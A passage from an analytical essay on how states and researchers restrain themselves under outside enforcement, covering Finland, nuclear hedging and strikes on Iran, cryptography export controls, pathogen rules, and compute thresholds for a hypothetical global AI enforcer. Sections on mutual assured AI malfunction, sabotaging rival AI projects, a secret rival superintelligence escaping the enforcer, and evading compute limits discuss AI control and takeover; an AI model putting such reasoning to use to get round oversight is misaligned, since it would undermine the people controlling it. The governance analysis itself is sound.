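The book contains little about Finland itself, so it can't be used to determine whether Finnish restraint was excessive. Its second factor is still relevant to a global enforcer. Finland could count on the Soviet Union to consider how the United States and its allies would react to an invasion. A global enforcer would have no rival, so governments under it would lack this protection.

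Underdal doubts that governments choose such patterns as a whole and wonders whether they emerge from many small decisions. The Finnish record fits his suspicion, because a publisher could turn down a book and a party leader could leave a rival out of a cabinet, each for defensible reasons, without anyone deciding how much freedom the country should give up.

### What Finns did when the pressure lifted

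Finns had probably wanted closer ties with Western Europe but held back until it was safe to pursue them. Finland joined EFTA as a full member in 1986 and the Council of Europe in 1989. In March 1992, two months after the 1948 treaty ended, it applied to join what became the European Union, which it entered in 1995.

Finland was free to apply to NATO from 1992, but for thirty years it didn't, and public support for joining remained low. Opinion changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Finland applied that May and joined on 4 April 2023. This history is poor evidence that Finns had secretly wanted to join since 1949. They may have preferred neutrality until a new danger changed their minds, or they may have grown used to a policy that began as a necessity. Scholars of China describe a similar difficulty in telling preference from habit when an old taboo starts to feel natural.

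Government archives opened since 1991 show that Finnish leaders tested their new freedom slowly. Kansikas writes that Mikhail Gorbachev, on a visit to Helsinki in October 1989, endorsed Finland's neutrality and indicated that the Soviet Union would stop controlling Finnish foreign policy. Finland waited until September 1990, a week after the treaty that settled Germany's status, to announce that it would interpret its own obligations more narrowly, and the Kremlin did not object. Finland asked to replace the 1948 treaty only in September 1991, after the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet bloc's military alliance, had dissolved.

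Soviet officials who specialised in Finland were still trying to keep the treaty, even though Gorbachev's own policy was moving the other way, and in August 1991 hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow. Finnish leaders might seem to have kept well within limits that no longer existed, but their caution would have looked wise if the coup had succeeded.

Some of the earlier restraint was also for show. For example, Finland secretly gave Western countries seismic data on nuclear tests. Yet in a secret operations order of 1952, Finnish officers planned for a Western attack and did not officially consider a Soviet one, so even confidential papers aren't a reliable guide to what they feared. Worldwide surveillance would make it harder for governments to act one way in public and another in secret.

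### Czechoslovakia's misjudgement

In 1968, Czechoslovakia's leaders went further than the Soviet Union would tolerate. Alexander Dubček, who became head of the Communist Party that January, relaxed censorship and promised a more humane socialism. He seems to have drawn a lesson from Hungary, which Soviet troops invaded in 1956 after its government allowed other parties to return and announced it was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Dubček repeatedly promised that Czechoslovakia would stay in the pact and that the Communist Party would keep its leading role. Soviet leaders warned him several times over the summer, but he believed he could satisfy them. Soviet and allied troops invaded on the night of 20 August.

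Afterwards, the Soviet Union claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger, a rule that became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. Dubček had inferred the Soviet limits from one famous case and wrongly assumed that it showed all of them.

Finland had far more political freedom in 1968 than Dubček had proposed for Czechoslovakia, and nobody invaded it. What Soviet leaders would tolerate depended on the country, since they expected a communist ally to remain communist and Finland to remain harmless. This explains why the Finnish model could look so different from different places. Quester (1990), in *Finlandization as a Problem or an Opportunity?*, observes that NATO spokesmen had used "Finlandization" to describe a danger to Western democracies, but that it might offer possibilities for the Baltic republics, then still under Soviet rule.

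### An authority that wanted something

The comparison with a narrow enforcer is limited because the Soviet Union had its own aims in Finland. It wanted a secure border, useful trade and a president it trusted, and it cared who sat in the cabinet. An enforcer that wanted only to prevent catastrophes would have no reason to freeze trade over two ministers, so its influence would probably spread less far into domestic politics than Finland's restraint suggests.

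Finland could bargain with the Soviet Union because the Soviet Union wanted things from it. Finland obtained its EFTA agreement partly by cutting tariffs on Soviet goods, and Kekkonen could use his reputation for reliability as leverage. A government that thought the night watchman had set a limit in the wrong place would have nothing comparable to offer.

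## States near the nuclear threshold

Some governments have gained something to bargain with by developing most of what a nuclear weapon requires and then stopping. They also face the closest thing today to narrow, forcible enforcement, since the United States and Israel have used sanctions, sabotage and air strikes to keep certain countries from getting this one technology. Both have other quarrels with the governments they punish, so neither is much like the disinterested night watchman.

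### Almost building a weapon

In the 1960s, many people expected dozens of countries to have nuclear weapons before long. That didn't happen, and Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) attributes this partly to nuclear hedging, in which a government keeps, or appears to keep, the ability to build a weapon within weeks or a few years but doesn't build one. Levite also credits the United States with creating a political climate that discouraged governments from going further.

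Other governments have to decide when hedging has gone too far, and the technology gives them several places to draw the line. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Centrifuges enrich it by raising that share to 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations or about 90 per cent for weapons. Engineers measure the work this takes as

P · V(p) + W · V(w) − F · V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x/(1 − x))

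F, P and W are the amounts of natural uranium, enriched product and waste, and the lowercase letters are their shares of uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, and each product contains the same total amount of uranium-235, the work is as follows.

| Level of enrichment | Where it matters | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Iran's limit under a 2015 agreement | 59% |
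| 20% | Some research reactors | 89% |
| 60% | Iran's highest declared level | 97% |
| 90% | Weapons | 100% |

A country that has enriched uranium to 60 per cent has already done nearly all the work needed to reach 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. An attacker who waited for 90 per cent would have very little time to act.

The amount of enriched uranium matters too. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is enough for ten weapons if enriched further, or about 44 kg for each. A government would also have to design the weapon and shape the uranium, which it could do in ordinary buildings that wouldn't stand out in satellite images. It could also expel the inspectors or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members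 can withdraw on three months' notice. A government may have passed one of these thresholds and still be well short of another.

### Programmes that never started

Nicholas Miller, who also studied red lines with Altman, thinks the most important restraint occurs much earlier. Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible in the late 1970s by writing it into law. Since then, he argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), sanctions have deterred governments from starting weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already running.

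Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and 18 of them depend so heavily on American trade and aid that the threat of sanctions makes them give up the idea. The other two start programmes and continue them even after the United States imposes sanctions. A researcher who counted only the imposed sanctions would conclude that sanctions never work, although the threat had stopped 18 of the 20 governments.

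Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's Nicholas Miller. To test whether US sanctions caused the decline, Miller compared governments by how much they depended on the United States. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he found that dependent governments were less likely to pursue weapons after the sanctions policies began, and that deterrence by sanctions accounted for most of the decline. His case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan suggest that threatening sanctions can even stop a programme under way, provided the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

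Countries that depend on American trade often also have American military protection, which gives them less need for a bomb. But many had that protection before the 1970s, so it doesn't easily explain the timing. The spread of the NPT, which took effect in 1970, is harder to separate from the threat of sanctions. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book for the scholarly forum ISSF, finds his emphasis on sanctions convincing.

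The United States wanted the governments Miller describes not to start weapons programmes, and they didn't, as Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions predicts. This doesn't show that they were too cautious. To find a restraint gap, a researcher would have to count the governments that also gave up civilian work the rules allowed. Miller's argument also implies that the countries still near the threshold are unusual, because those most afraid of sanctions would have dropped out earlier.

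### Where the bombs fall

Whether a country comes under attack depends on more than its level of technology. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when their foreign policies were far apart, and when the target was highly autocratic.

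Japan's case shows that the response to nuclear hedging depends heavily on which state is hedging. Japan owns around 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of weapons, though most of it is in Britain and France. In 1969, a Japanese foreign ministry planning document recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons while not possessing them for the time being. No state has bombed Japan's nuclear plants. Japan is a democracy and an American ally, and it admits inspectors, so the powers best able to attack it have little reason to. An enforcer required to act solely on the quantity of plutonium a state held would have had to stop Japan long before many countries that worry their neighbours more.

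Hedging can also be useful in itself. Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) finds that the capacity to build nuclear weapons can help a country deter others and gain influence, because its adversaries know it might build them if pushed. But the same capacity can set off conflicts and arms races.

Preventive strikes have had mixed results. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's programme had been drifting before the raid and that Saddam Hussein had not firmly committed to building a weapon. The attack strengthened his resolve, and Iraq began working secretly on uranium enrichment. It had made considerable progress by the Gulf War of 1991, although international inspectors visited its declared sites throughout.

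Saddam might have made the same commitment later without the raid, and he would then have had a reactor as well. After Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, no comparable secret programme came to light. Still, the Iraqi case shows that a government can respond to enforcement by hiding its nuclear work.

### Iran before the strikes

In 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. The line roughly represented the amount of uranium enriched to 20 per cent that Iran would need for one weapon. Iran continued enriching, but it converted some of this uranium into a form harder to enrich further, and its remaining stock stayed below that amount. The precise threat seems to have worked, though Iran came close to the line.

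The 2015 agreement set published limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the main limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018 anyway and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent.

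Iran was hedging almost openly. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. This let Iran run an advanced programme while claiming that building a weapon was its red line, according to *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor* ("The war the US started is making its nightmare come true"), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. *Bombs that pushed Iran across the rubicon*, a Tehran Times article hostile to the United States, reports that a former head of the programme said in 2024 that Iran had "all the pieces" of a bomb but had not assembled them. It also cites the American director of national intelligence's testimony in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

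On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel began bombing on 13 June, the day inspectors were due to visit the plant, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Seventeen months later, inspectors had still not seen the plant and could not confirm where it was (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*).

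### What force achieved

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes. It later let inspectors into most of the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. On 27 February 2026, the agency reported that it couldn't tell how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was or whether all enrichment had stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The next day, the United States and Israel began a second war, which killed Khamenei. A truce in April ended 40 days of bombing, but the conflict continued. In early December, the American navy was still blockading Iran, and President Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

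There is little sign that the strikes made Iran's government more restrained. Its officials say it has stopped enriching uranium because the plants at Natanz and Fordow are damaged, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If they are telling the truth, the attackers achieved something real by taking away Iran's ability to enrich, at least for a while, but Iran did not stop out of caution.

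The evidence of concealment is stronger. In February 2026, the IAEA and Western powers believed that most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. By September, the agency could say only that it believed more than 200 kg remained at one site. That month, its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but Russia and China could veto any action.

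Iran has a reason to hide its uranium even if it doesn't intend to build a weapon. In late November, its nuclear chief again refused to admit inspectors to the bombed sites unless the IAEA condemned the attacks. Iranian officials also claim that inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose targets, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *إيران تتحدى الوكالة الذرية وترفض تفتيش منشآتها النووية* ("Iran defies the atomic agency and refuses inspection of its nuclear facilities"). Refusing inspections could protect a secret weapons programme, a bargaining chip or what is left after the bombing. By June 2026, Western officials thought Iran more likely to pursue a weapon secretly than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*, though their assessment doesn't establish that Iran is doing so.

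More Iranian public figures now say they want a bomb. Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said on television in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, he would support building one (*From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, by the Israeli research institute INSS). In November 2026, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, said a review of NPT membership and of Iran's defence doctrine was unavoidable (*Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*, Tehran Times). The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Paradoxul războiului din Iran* ("The paradox of the Iran war") reports that an anonymous insider told the Financial Times that support within the system for a weapon had risen from almost nothing to over half since Khamenei's death.

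Some of this may be bargaining. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, quoted in the same article, thinks Iran is more likely to trade its nuclear infrastructure for concessions than to rush for a bomb. The war also killed the author of the religious ruling, and his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not said publicly whether he will uphold it. People who had always wanted a weapon may therefore just feel freer to say so.

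Iran's top security official said in November that the leadership was discussing its nuclear doctrine but had made no new decision, according to a Bulgarian account of New York Times reporting, *Повече иранци искат ядрена бомба сега, отколкото преди войната на Тръмп* ("More Iranians want a nuclear bomb now than before Trump's war"). Analysts quoted there say Khamenei had tried to deter attacks by being ambiguous about a bomb without acquiring one. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, such ambiguity makes a stronger state hesitate. Israel and the United States treated it as a reason to attack, which gives other states near the threshold an argument for completing a weapon.

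### Sabotage between AI rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect similar threats between states that develop advanced AI, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. They would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not try for dominance.

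*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or tampering with an AI model and escalate to destroying data centres. The threat alone might lead governments to police themselves and avoid provocative projects. But the paper's precedents include cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, which did not produce lasting restraint. Iran later enriched uranium further, and North Korea has nuclear weapons.

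Critics object that MAIM's trigger is unclear. A rival might attack when a training run passed a certain size, when AI systems took over most of the work of designing their successors, or when one system began improving itself without human help. AI projects have no equivalent of the 44 kg yardstick for uranium, and progress can come from a better algorithm that satellites would not detect. Under such a threat, a cautious government might stop very early, while one that expected an attack whatever it did might disperse its data centres and speed up its work.

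Better security for AI projects could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that covert sabotage may become infeasible, so that MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. If a government protected its AI project from hackers, its rivals would then have to either accept the project or start a war.

### Why some states keep going

In the laboratory example, the penalty applied at every point beyond the line. But a state that finishes a nuclear weapon may escape the penalty, because attacking it becomes too dangerous. Antena 3 reports that Iranian supporters of a bomb cite North Korea for this reason.

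Suppose staying at the threshold is worth 40 to a government, a finished weapon is worth 100, and being attacked is worth −200. Giving up the programme is worth 0 but may protect the government from attack. If it tries to finish a weapon secretly, it succeeds with probability p and is attacked otherwise, so the attempt is worth 100p − 200(1 − p). The minimum p that justifies the attempt depends on what happens to governments that do not try.

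| Risk of attack at the threshold | Risk of attack after giving up | Best choice without a secret attempt | Chance of success that would justify an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Stay at the threshold | 80% |
| 50% | None | Give up | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | Stay at the threshold | 40% |

Threats persuade hedgers to give up the nuclear option only if giving it up makes them safe. If it doesn't, secretly trying to build a weapon becomes attractive even when the odds of success are much worse. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, surrendered his weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air power helped rebels overthrow him. The Americans and Israelis had their own reasons for talking about a change of government in Iran in 2026, but such talk makes it harder to promise that a disarmed Iran would be safe. Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief for governments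 that accept a bargain, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes too.

Governments still near the nuclear threshold tend to stay there, move closer or hide their activities. The simple idea that governments restrain themselves more than they need to does not predict this, although it may fit many of those that never started a nuclear programme. Restraint also brought Finland a reward that Iran did not get, since the Soviet Union left Finland's political system alone.

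If a superintelligent enforcer detected almost every secret attempt, p would be close to zero and no government in the table would try. But a government in the last row would still stay at the threshold, because giving up that position would not protect it. If a government or company doubted that the enforcer saw everything, the most tempting secret project would be a rival superintelligence, since success could end the enforcer's power to punish anyone.

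## Cryptography research under American export controls

American export controls on cryptography covered ideas as well as equipment. This made them harder to apply than controls on uranium or centrifuges, which inspectors can weigh or count. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society to which he belonged. He warned that publishing work on encryption might violate arms-export law, and that an upcoming symposium could expose the IEEE and the speakers to prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

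Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the speakers, had recently shown with Whitfield Diffie how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might tap. Hellman thought the penalty was about five years in jail, according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, and he consulted the university's lawyer. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back the speakers. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

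Wallerstein mentions no withdrawn papers. A student would have risked a large loss for a small share of the benefit, like the safety officer in the earlier example. The professors moved that risk to people and institutions better able to bear it, and the research came out.

In 1978, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date for the order. After protests, it withdrew the order within a few months. In 1980, the NSA objected to two research proposals at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, but the foundation paid for both.

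The NSA and a group of academics then agreed on a voluntary system in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. By 1982, the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. If those papers were typical, a researcher who avoided the whole subject would have given up about 22 harmless papers for every sensitive one. But researchers with the most sensitive results may not have submitted them.

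### Books and disks

The law was still unclear in the 1990s. The State Department's list of munitions included software that could keep information secret, and unpublished knowledge about cryptography could count as "technical data". The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study for Congress, describes how officials decided on export licences case by case. They could take as long as they liked and refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest. Sometimes they couldn't explain a refusal because the reasons were classified.

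Even the meaning of "export" was unclear. The Council found no formal document establishing whether an American exported a program by putting it on the internet, or only when a foreigner downloaded it. Professors were unsure whether they could teach cryptography to foreign graduate students. *Crypto Controls in the USA* (1994), a mailing list post, argued that most American libraries had munitions on their shelves, because letting a foreigner read a book containing encryption software counted as export.

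In 1994, officials told Philip Karn, a network engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing complete encryption programs but would need a licence to export the same programs on a disk. Karn sued, and a federal court dismissed his case in 1996.

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. Other programmers learned that such a release could bring years of legal trouble, but they still didn't know whether it was a crime.

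PGP's supporters used the exemption for books. In 1995, MIT Press printed the program's source code, the text that programmers write. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software. The distinction between paper and disks made little sense as a way to protect secrets, but people who knew what the rule allowed did as much as they could within it.

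### Who held back

The best evidence of avoidance comes from people who gave up something specific. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put a few encryption programs on his course website to show how computers work. In 1997, officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence for an electronic copy. He kept the programs off the site and went to court.

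FreeS/WAN, a project to encrypt internet traffic, had its programmers work outside the United States. It refused all code from American citizens and residents, even small bug fixes, according to its *Cryptography Export Restrictions*. The programmers still did the work, but without the help of many people who could have improved it. RSA Data Security, an American company, agreed to fund Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software that might be stronger than what it could easily export from the United States.

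The Council's most revealing example is Kerberos, a program that checks users' identities on a network. The rules exempted software that only checked identities, but Kerberos could also encrypt messages. Most sites that distributed it therefore removed all of its cryptographic code, including the code it needed for checking identities. As far as the Council knew, nobody had asked for a formal decision on a version without the message encryption. If officials would have approved that version, the sites did not need to remove the identity-checking code.

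Software companies also changed how they designed their products. One was reluctant to divide its program into modules, a normal engineering practice, because officials might worry that a foreign customer would swap in stronger encryption. The NSA was willing to discuss a design early but, unlike an authority that gives binding advance rulings, would not promise a licence. The Council concluded that technical progress clearly suffered because companies had to stay well within vague limits.

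General complaints about lost business are weaker evidence. In 1993 an industry group claimed that the controls put $6 to $9 billion of American revenue at risk. A survey that year found known losses of $160 million. The Council couldn't estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Losses from the controls are hard to measure because a foreign customer who never asks an American firm for a bid leaves no record of a lost sale, and one who buys elsewhere may just want a lower price.

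Officials responded to the complaints by saying they approved nearly all applications. Companies said they had never applied to export some products because officials had told them informally that they would be refused. Both statements could be true, so the approval rate is a poor measure of the controls' influence, just as the number of times the night watchman intervenes is a poor measure of its influence. Several companies would speak to the Council only in confidence because they feared that criticism would hurt their next application.

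### Forty bits

The rule for mass-market software was quite clear. From 1992, companies could export it fairly easily if it used certain encryption methods with a 40-bit key. The Council could find no technical basis for that key length and thought it was probably a political compromise.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single computer that tested 830,000 keys a second and could have tried them all in 15 days. A 56-bit key, the American government's standard at the time, has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same machine would have needed up to 2,750 years to find one.

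Companies exported encryption right up to the 40-bit limit, but they kept well away from limits that depended on an official's judgement. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops and put a 40-bit version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Far more Americans used the weak version because it was easier to get, although no law limited encryption inside the United States. Making and supporting two versions was expensive, so other companies sold the weaker one everywhere.

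The 1992 arrangement also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that computers used to establish a secure connection. In 2015, when the limit was no longer in force, many browsers and web servers still contained code for these weak "export-grade" keys, and researchers announced two attacks that exploited that code.

In the first attack, FREAK, an attacker on the network between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The site sends one, and a faulty browser accepts it even though it had asked for a stronger key. The attacker could break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing, then read or change the traffic. The NSA's public website was among those exposed.

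The second attack, Logjam, forced a similar downgrade in the method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could spend about a week on calculations for that number and then break each connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. A global enforcer could do similar damage if it required AI developers to build in a weakness for its own use, such as a hidden way to shut a system down, and somebody else found it.

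### How the controls loosened

Meyer's letter and the later threats did not stop cryptography from growing, though the field might have grown faster without the controls. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers in 1982, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. By March 1996, a survey cited by the Council had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, hundreds of them foreign.

Some researchers fought the rules directly. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that exporters could almost never challenge a licensing decision in court unless they claimed a violation of their constitutional rights. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, made that claim in 1995. The trial judge found that source code was speech, and an appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote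 that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion".

The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. President Clinton had already moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. From January 2000, programmers could publish encryption source code if they notified the government. That April, another appeals court held that the Constitution protected Junger's code too.

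Mozilla, the project that had taken over the code of Netscape's browser, released source code for its security features within four weeks of the new rules, but FreeS/WAN was still refusing American help that August. One of its developers pointed out in an email that the concessions were not Supreme Court decisions and "could be reversed with one stroke of a bureaucrat's pen" (Spencer 2000, *Crypto*). Congress had recently tightened the rules on satellite technology in much that way. If FreeS/WAN had accepted American code and the rules had changed back, it might have had to rewrite large parts of its software, whereas waiting meant missing some bug fixes. Its caution was therefore reasonable even though the restriction had gone.

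Cryptographers could resist the export controls because they could sue or work abroad, and foreigners could write what Americans were afraid to. American officials were also divided. The National Science Foundation paid for work that the NSA disliked, and Congress's advisers recommended looser controls. Under a global enforcer, researchers would have no foreign country to work in, and a court could help them only if the enforcer was designed to obey it. Even then, the court would have to rule quickly, whereas Bernstein waited more than four years for the appeals court's ruling.

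### Counting the cost in pathogen research

These cases show what particular people gave up, but not how much research was lost overall because of the controls. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure this kind of loss in another field. After someone posted anthrax spores to American offices in 2001, killing five people, Congress passed two laws that restricted who could possess certain dangerous microbes. Laboratories had to register, and their staff had to pass security checks.

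Dias and colleagues compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. They separated out work that used live, virulent microbes, since the laws affected it most directly. They used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a comparison. Output rose after 2002, as did the numbers of researchers and collaborating institutions. But funding had also risen, and each paper cost much more. Morse (2015) gives the figures in *Pathogen Security*.

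| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* figure leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Morse argues that the remaining rise may also have other causes, such as a shift towards expensive animal experiments in high-security laboratories. He worked for the agency that ran the controls and had helped design an earlier version of them, but his objection is sound. A sudden increase in funding would also temporarily lower the number of papers per dollar, because new laboratories take years to publish.

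Some effects look more like caution. Authors left the regulated fields faster than they left *Klebsiella* research. American scientists also wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, but only in work that did not use live, virulent bacteria, where the laws had the least direct force. In a survey that Morse cites, 93 per cent of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these microbes, yet many feared an accidental breach would damage their careers.

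Unlike the cryptography rules, the pathogen laws came with a published list, so a scientist could easily find out whether they covered the microbe she studied. Much of the burden came from inventories, paperwork and security upgrades, which clear rules about coverage don't remove. Anthrax research grew anyway because the American government wanted more of it and paid for it. Under a global enforcer, laboratories whose governments couldn't afford to do the same would probably drop the work.

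## Bright-line rules or flexible standards for the enforcer's mandate

A bright-line rule, such as the American list of dangerous microbes, specifies in advance what people may not do. The officials who licensed encryption exports applied a standard, the national interest, and decided case by case what it required. The great powers would have to choose between a rule and a standard for each duty in the enforcer's mandate.

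### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the work needed to write and apply each kind of law. Lawmakers who write a rule must decide in advance exactly which acts to forbid, but people can then apply it easily. A standard is easier to write, but everyone it might cover has to guess how it applies or pay for advice, and the authority has to think through each case. Rules are therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

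Suppose a rule costs $1,000 to write and $1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs $100 to write and $10 each time. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 100 decisions. If only three organisations ever try a technology, and each requires one decision, the rule costs $1,003 in total and the standard $130.

Two points favour rules for dangers that people already understand, such as smallpox or an army crossing a border. First, Kaplow's reasoning includes the effort of everyone who has to work out what the law requires, as well as the authority's. The enforcer might halt one virus experiment in thirty years, while thousands of laboratories asked every year whether the mandate covered their work. Second, a superintelligence could write rules and judge cases with almost no effort, so most of the remaining work would fall to the people trying to find out what it forbade.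 Neither point helps with an AI design that nobody has invented yet. Catastrophic technologies otherwise seem to suit standards, because there are few of them, each is new, and developers may have moved on by the time lawmakers understand one well enough to write a rule.

Kaplow also distinguishes vagueness from complexity. People who call rules crude are often comparing a simple rule with a complicated standard. But a rule can list organisms, quantities and equipment over 400 pages, and a standard can be simple, such as a ban on "excessive" speed that courts apply by considering only the speed. A large company can hire people to read 400 pages, while a small university laboratory might drop the subject. If the mandate instead uses a vague standard such as "unreasonable risk", neither can look up how the enforcer will interpret it next year.

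### A limit on computation

Some AI laws already use bright lines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds set at a fixed value of some quantity, usually the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump has since revoked, used 10²⁶. Crossing these thresholds brings extra scrutiny. The enforcer's mandate could go further and ban, for example, any training run above 10²⁸ operations.

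Developers would find this limit easy to follow. Endicott and Yeung (2021) point out in *The Death of Law?* that a precise limit can be more useful to officials than to the people it binds. A legal limit on blood alcohol tells a police officer with a breathalyser when to act but gives drivers little guidance. But an AI company can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, so it could plan a run at 99 per cent of the limit and leave almost no restraint gap, much as software companies exported encryption with keys right up to the 40-bit limit.

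The limit would be a poor measure of danger. It would cover an enormous model that only forecast the weather, but a dangerous system could stay under it if developers built on existing models or let a smaller model compute for longer during use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold imposes duties on computation after training. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

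Better algorithms would also make the limit outdated, because they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly two to six a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate from 231 language models equivalent to a factor of about 2.7. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a higher range of 3 to 60, and a direct comparison of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a median of about 10, though that paper calls the method quite unreliable.

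Suppose a system capable of defeating the enforcer takes 10²⁸ operations to train when the mandate begins.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | How often the limit must fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | Every 3 years and 4 months |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²⁵ | Every 2 years and 1 month |
| 6 times | 1 × 10²⁴ | Every 15 months |
| 10 times | 1 × 10²³ | Every year |

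A limit fixed at 10²⁸ operations would soon let dangerous systems through. If the limit fell by two-thirds a year to keep up with a threefold yearly gain, after five years it would be lower than the threshold in Biden's order and would cover many more companies and harmless models. A graphics card that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second could do about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. At a threefold yearly gain, one such card could train a dangerous system in a year's running time after about 14 years of progress, and at a sixfold gain after a little over eight. *The Closing Window* predicts that limits on computation will become unworkable at around that point. The enforcer would then have to monitor everyone who owned such a card or find another rule.

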